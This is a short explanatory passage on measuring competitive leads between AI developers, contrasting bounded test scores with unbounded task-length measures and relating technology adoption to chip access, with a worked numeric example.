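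Whether a lead widens or closes can depend on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. It proves that the gap between them eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 percent. On measures without a limit, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, the gap can persist or keep growing.

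An AI developer's lead can shrink for customers with short tasks while it grows for those with long ones. Suppose the leader's AI fails at 1 percent of the steps in a task and the follower's at 10 percent, and some years later the failure rates are 0.01 percent and 1 percent. For a single step, the difference in success rates has shrunk from 9 percentage points to about 1. But if a task has 100 steps and any failure ruins it, the leader's success rate has risen from 37 to 99 percent and the follower's from almost zero to 37 percent, so the difference has grown from 37 points to 62.

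Comparisons of models also miss differences in how widely people use them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) reports that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, although new technologies were reaching poorer countries sooner than before. The paper distinguishes when a technology arrives in a country from how much people there use it. A follower could likewise match the leader's best model within months but still fall behind economically if it had too few chips to run the model for most of its businesses.
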